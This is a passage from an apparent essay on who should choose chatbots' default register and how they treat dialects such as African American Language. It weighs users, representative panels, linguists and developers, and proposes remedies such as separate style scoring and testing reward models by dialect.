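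Users have a better claim than raters to set the defaults because they are the ones who read the answers. Someone can prefer short, blunt answers at work and chatty ones at home, and no general default will provide both. ChatGPT's Personalization menu lets people choose a base style and tone and adjust features such as warmth and emoji. They can also ask for a different register.

People tend to leave defaults alone. Many left Microsoft Word's grammar checker on, even though its green line showed them it was running. Chatbot users may never think of the chatbot's formality as a setting. The default matters most for people who use ChatGPT without signing in, because they are unlikely to have saved any preferences.

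An assistant could instead infer a preference from how the user writes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several limits on this in the October version of the Spec. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. It shouldn't treat one request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask.

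These limits suit dialect well. A user who writes "this rice been out all night, it still good?" gives some evidence of wanting a casual answer, but hardly any of wanting one in African American Language. "I'd probably bin it, it might make you ill" matches the user's register without copying their grammar. If the user asks for dialect, the model can use it for that conversation, but it shouldn't default to dialect in a cover letter the next day.

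Not imitating a dialect unless the user asks also fits what dialect speakers have told researchers. Many preferred replies in standard English, and some found imitations stereotyped. These replies needn't be formal, because standard English can be casual.

Training may still work against this kind of adaptation. Reward models preferred mainstream English almost as strongly after a question in African American Language as after one in the mainstream variety. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a rule about adapting to users is a goal, and testing is needed to find out whether the models meet it.

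### Public panels

A representative panel could give a default the public's consent, which neither a company nor its raters can provide. In jury learning, which Coyne treats as an example of authority, a developer models how each rater would judge an answer, then chooses which groups should decide and in what proportions. Mitchell Gordon and his co-inventors argued that no system can satisfy everyone, so "we have to make a choice".

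A majority may well choose standard English. Suppose a panel of 100 people votes on whether raters should treat dialect grammar as correct. Ten members speak the dialect and all vote yes, along with 36 of the other 90. The proposal fails by 54 votes to 46. If the organisers instead give half the seats to dialect speakers and each group votes in the same proportions, it passes by 70 to 30. The result depends on how the seats are allocated, so whoever allocates them has much of the power that the panel was supposed to take from the developer.

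Both panels are defensible. Coyne distinguishes representation, which gives groups seats in proportion to their numbers, from diversity, which ensures that a wide range of people take part. Proportional seats suit a vote about what the public wants, but extra seats for dialect speakers make more sense for discovering harms, because outsiders may not notice that an imitation is insulting. Coyne also describes a training method that prioritizes whichever group the model serves worst, which would protect a small group without giving it a majority.

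Dialect speakers might not agree on the defaults. Some would probably want raters to accept their grammar, while others would worry that a chatbot trained that way would write to them in their dialect.

It is also unclear which public should vote. Coyne's argument depends on a sample of the people the decision affects, and people use English all over the world. A panel of Americans has no obvious right to decide whether "delve" sounds natural in Lagos. A separate panel for each country would be fairer, but the panels could produce conflicting rules for one model.

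A panel can also lose control over how its principles are applied after it votes. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training with written principles, a language model applies the principles to possible answers. Researchers have since tried Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, such as a representative panel, writes the principles. If that body votes for "prefer the clearer answer", the model still rates the clarity of "cold make the starch harden" using associations from training text, which is mostly in standard English. The principle could then penalize dialect, even though nobody voted for that. To prevent this, a panel would have to judge sample answers as well as principles.

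### Linguists and plain-language bodies

Linguists can correct factual errors that other candidates might build into a rule. They can explain that leaving the "-s" off "makes" is regular grammar in several dialects, and that "gotoe teh stoe" is mostly bad typing. A guideline that calls both "grammatical errors" is inaccurate, regardless of how a company wants its assistant to sound.

A description of how people speak doesn't determine how a chatbot should answer them. Most linguists would agree that the consistent rules of African American Language are a reason not to mark a user's grammar as wrong, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should use the dialect. That decision also requires a judgement about what the assistant is for, and expertise in grammar gives a linguist no special right to make it.

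Plain-language bodies often give good reasons for their rules. For example, most readers find "use" easier than "utilize", and a developer can test this by asking people to find information in two versions of an answer. These reasons don't apply when both versions are equally easy. Plain English is also a matter of taste, and Chukwudera's defence of elaborate Nigerian English shows that not all readers share that taste.

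Experts could also advise on the documents themselves. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world now publish descriptions of intended behaviour, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them. The paper proposes some guidance and identifies eight open problems. Such guidance could include a requirement to say which variety of English a rule about "correct grammar" refers to.

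### Dividing the decision

None of the candidates should set every default. Coyne's main recommendation is to divide rating into separate questions and choose suitable people for each. Applied to English, it might look like this:

| Question | Who is best placed to answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is this form an error or part of a dialect? | Linguists and speakers of the dialect | It is a question of fact |
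| Can readers understand the answer? | A wide range of readers | A developer can test it directly |
| Does this imitation of a dialect sound insulting? | Speakers of that dialect | It depends on how they hear it |
| How formal should the assistant be when it speaks as itself? | The developer, with evidence from users | No answer is correct, and the developer is accountable |
| What should a user's own letter sound like? | The user | The user is the one speaking |
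| May the assistant serve dialect speakers less well? | No one, by preference alone | It concerns fair treatment, and style doesn't excuse it |

The fourth row gives the developer a good deal of power, which on balance seems right for an assistant's own voice, because someone has to choose a default and users can override it. But this holds only if the developer publishes its choice and makes it easy to change. The argument also doesn't cover the last row, because owning a model doesn't justify giving worse answers to people who write in dialect, even if it may justify a formal tone.

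Dividing the work costs more, as Coyne acknowledges, because each question may need its own raters and checks. The developer also has to decide how much each answer counts in training. Raters who give a single overall rating already weigh style against accuracy, but nobody has to write down the weights.

### Remedies and their effects

Publishing guidelines and rater profiles would take developers little effort, although researchers haven't measured whether it changes a model's English. OpenAI reports that it has revised its Model Spec many times in response to public comments, and it keeps a public changelog. It has also released tests that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so outsiders can check whether its models follow the Spec. Such tests need specific rules, because it is much harder to test whether style "adapts to what people prefer" than whether answers use contractions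 in casual conversation.

The Spec also does not replace the instructions that raters follow. OpenAI says the Spec is mainly for people who want to understand the company's intentions, and it leaves out many internal policies. A useful publication would include the tie-breaks and sample answers, because they contained much of the preference for standard English in the published guidelines. A rater profile could give totals for country, first language and variety of English without identifying anyone. It should also include the number of raters the developer rejected for disagreeing with its staff.

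**Scoring style apart from correctness** makes the weight given to style visible. Suppose raters score two replies about leftover rice from 1 to 5 for accuracy and formality, and the developer combines the scores like this:

overall score = accuracy + w × formality

The leaflet's reply gets 5 for both accuracy and formality. The friend's hedged reply ("I'd probably bin it, it might make you ill") gets 5 for accuracy and 1 for formality. If w, the weight on formality, is 0.1, the leaflet's reply scores 5.5 and the friend's 5.1. Under the usual formula, a reward model built on those scores would predict that raters prefer the leaflet's reply about 60 per cent of the time. If w is 0, the replies tie. The developer could publish w, or let users set it. If raters give only one overall rating, they apply an unknown weight of their own.

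Coyne cites research in which rating each aspect separately worked better than giving one overall rating. But separate questions did little to help the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment. If a confident tone keeps a rater from noticing an error, asking for a separate accuracy rating won't help the rater find it.

Developers should keep raters' disagreements in the data so that a narrow majority doesn't look unanimous. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the formal reply, the gap between the two reward scores should be ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer records only the winner, a reward model may learn a much larger gap.

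But preference training can undo the benefit. If two replies start out equally likely and the penalty is β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the formal one by e^(0.41 / 0.1), or about 58. The model then writes the formal reply 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of raters preferred the casual one. Preserving the minority's votes helps only if a later stage uses them, either to match the percentages or to learn which users want which style. Yuan and colleagues' models predicted people best when they learned from all answers equally, which is some evidence for matching.

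Testing reward models by dialect is the remedy with the clearest measure of success, as long as the test separates style from content. If a reward model prefers a reply in standard English to the same reply in dialect, that may be what users want. A better test pairs a correct answer in dialect with a wrong answer in standard English. Preferring the wrong answer is a failure regardless of what tone the assistant should have. GPT-4 failed a similar test in Wu and Aji's experiment, though with a learner's grammar instead of a dialect.

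Speakers of the dialect should write the test answers, because machine translations can give misleading results. The developer should also test questions written in different dialects, since users who write in dialect may get less helpful answers even when the replies are in standard English.

A test finds the problem but doesn't fix it, and the corrections researchers have tried so far, such as translating preference data into African American Language or asking models to be fair, have had little or inconsistent effect. A developer should therefore repeat the test after each correction and whenever it changes the guidelines or the base model.
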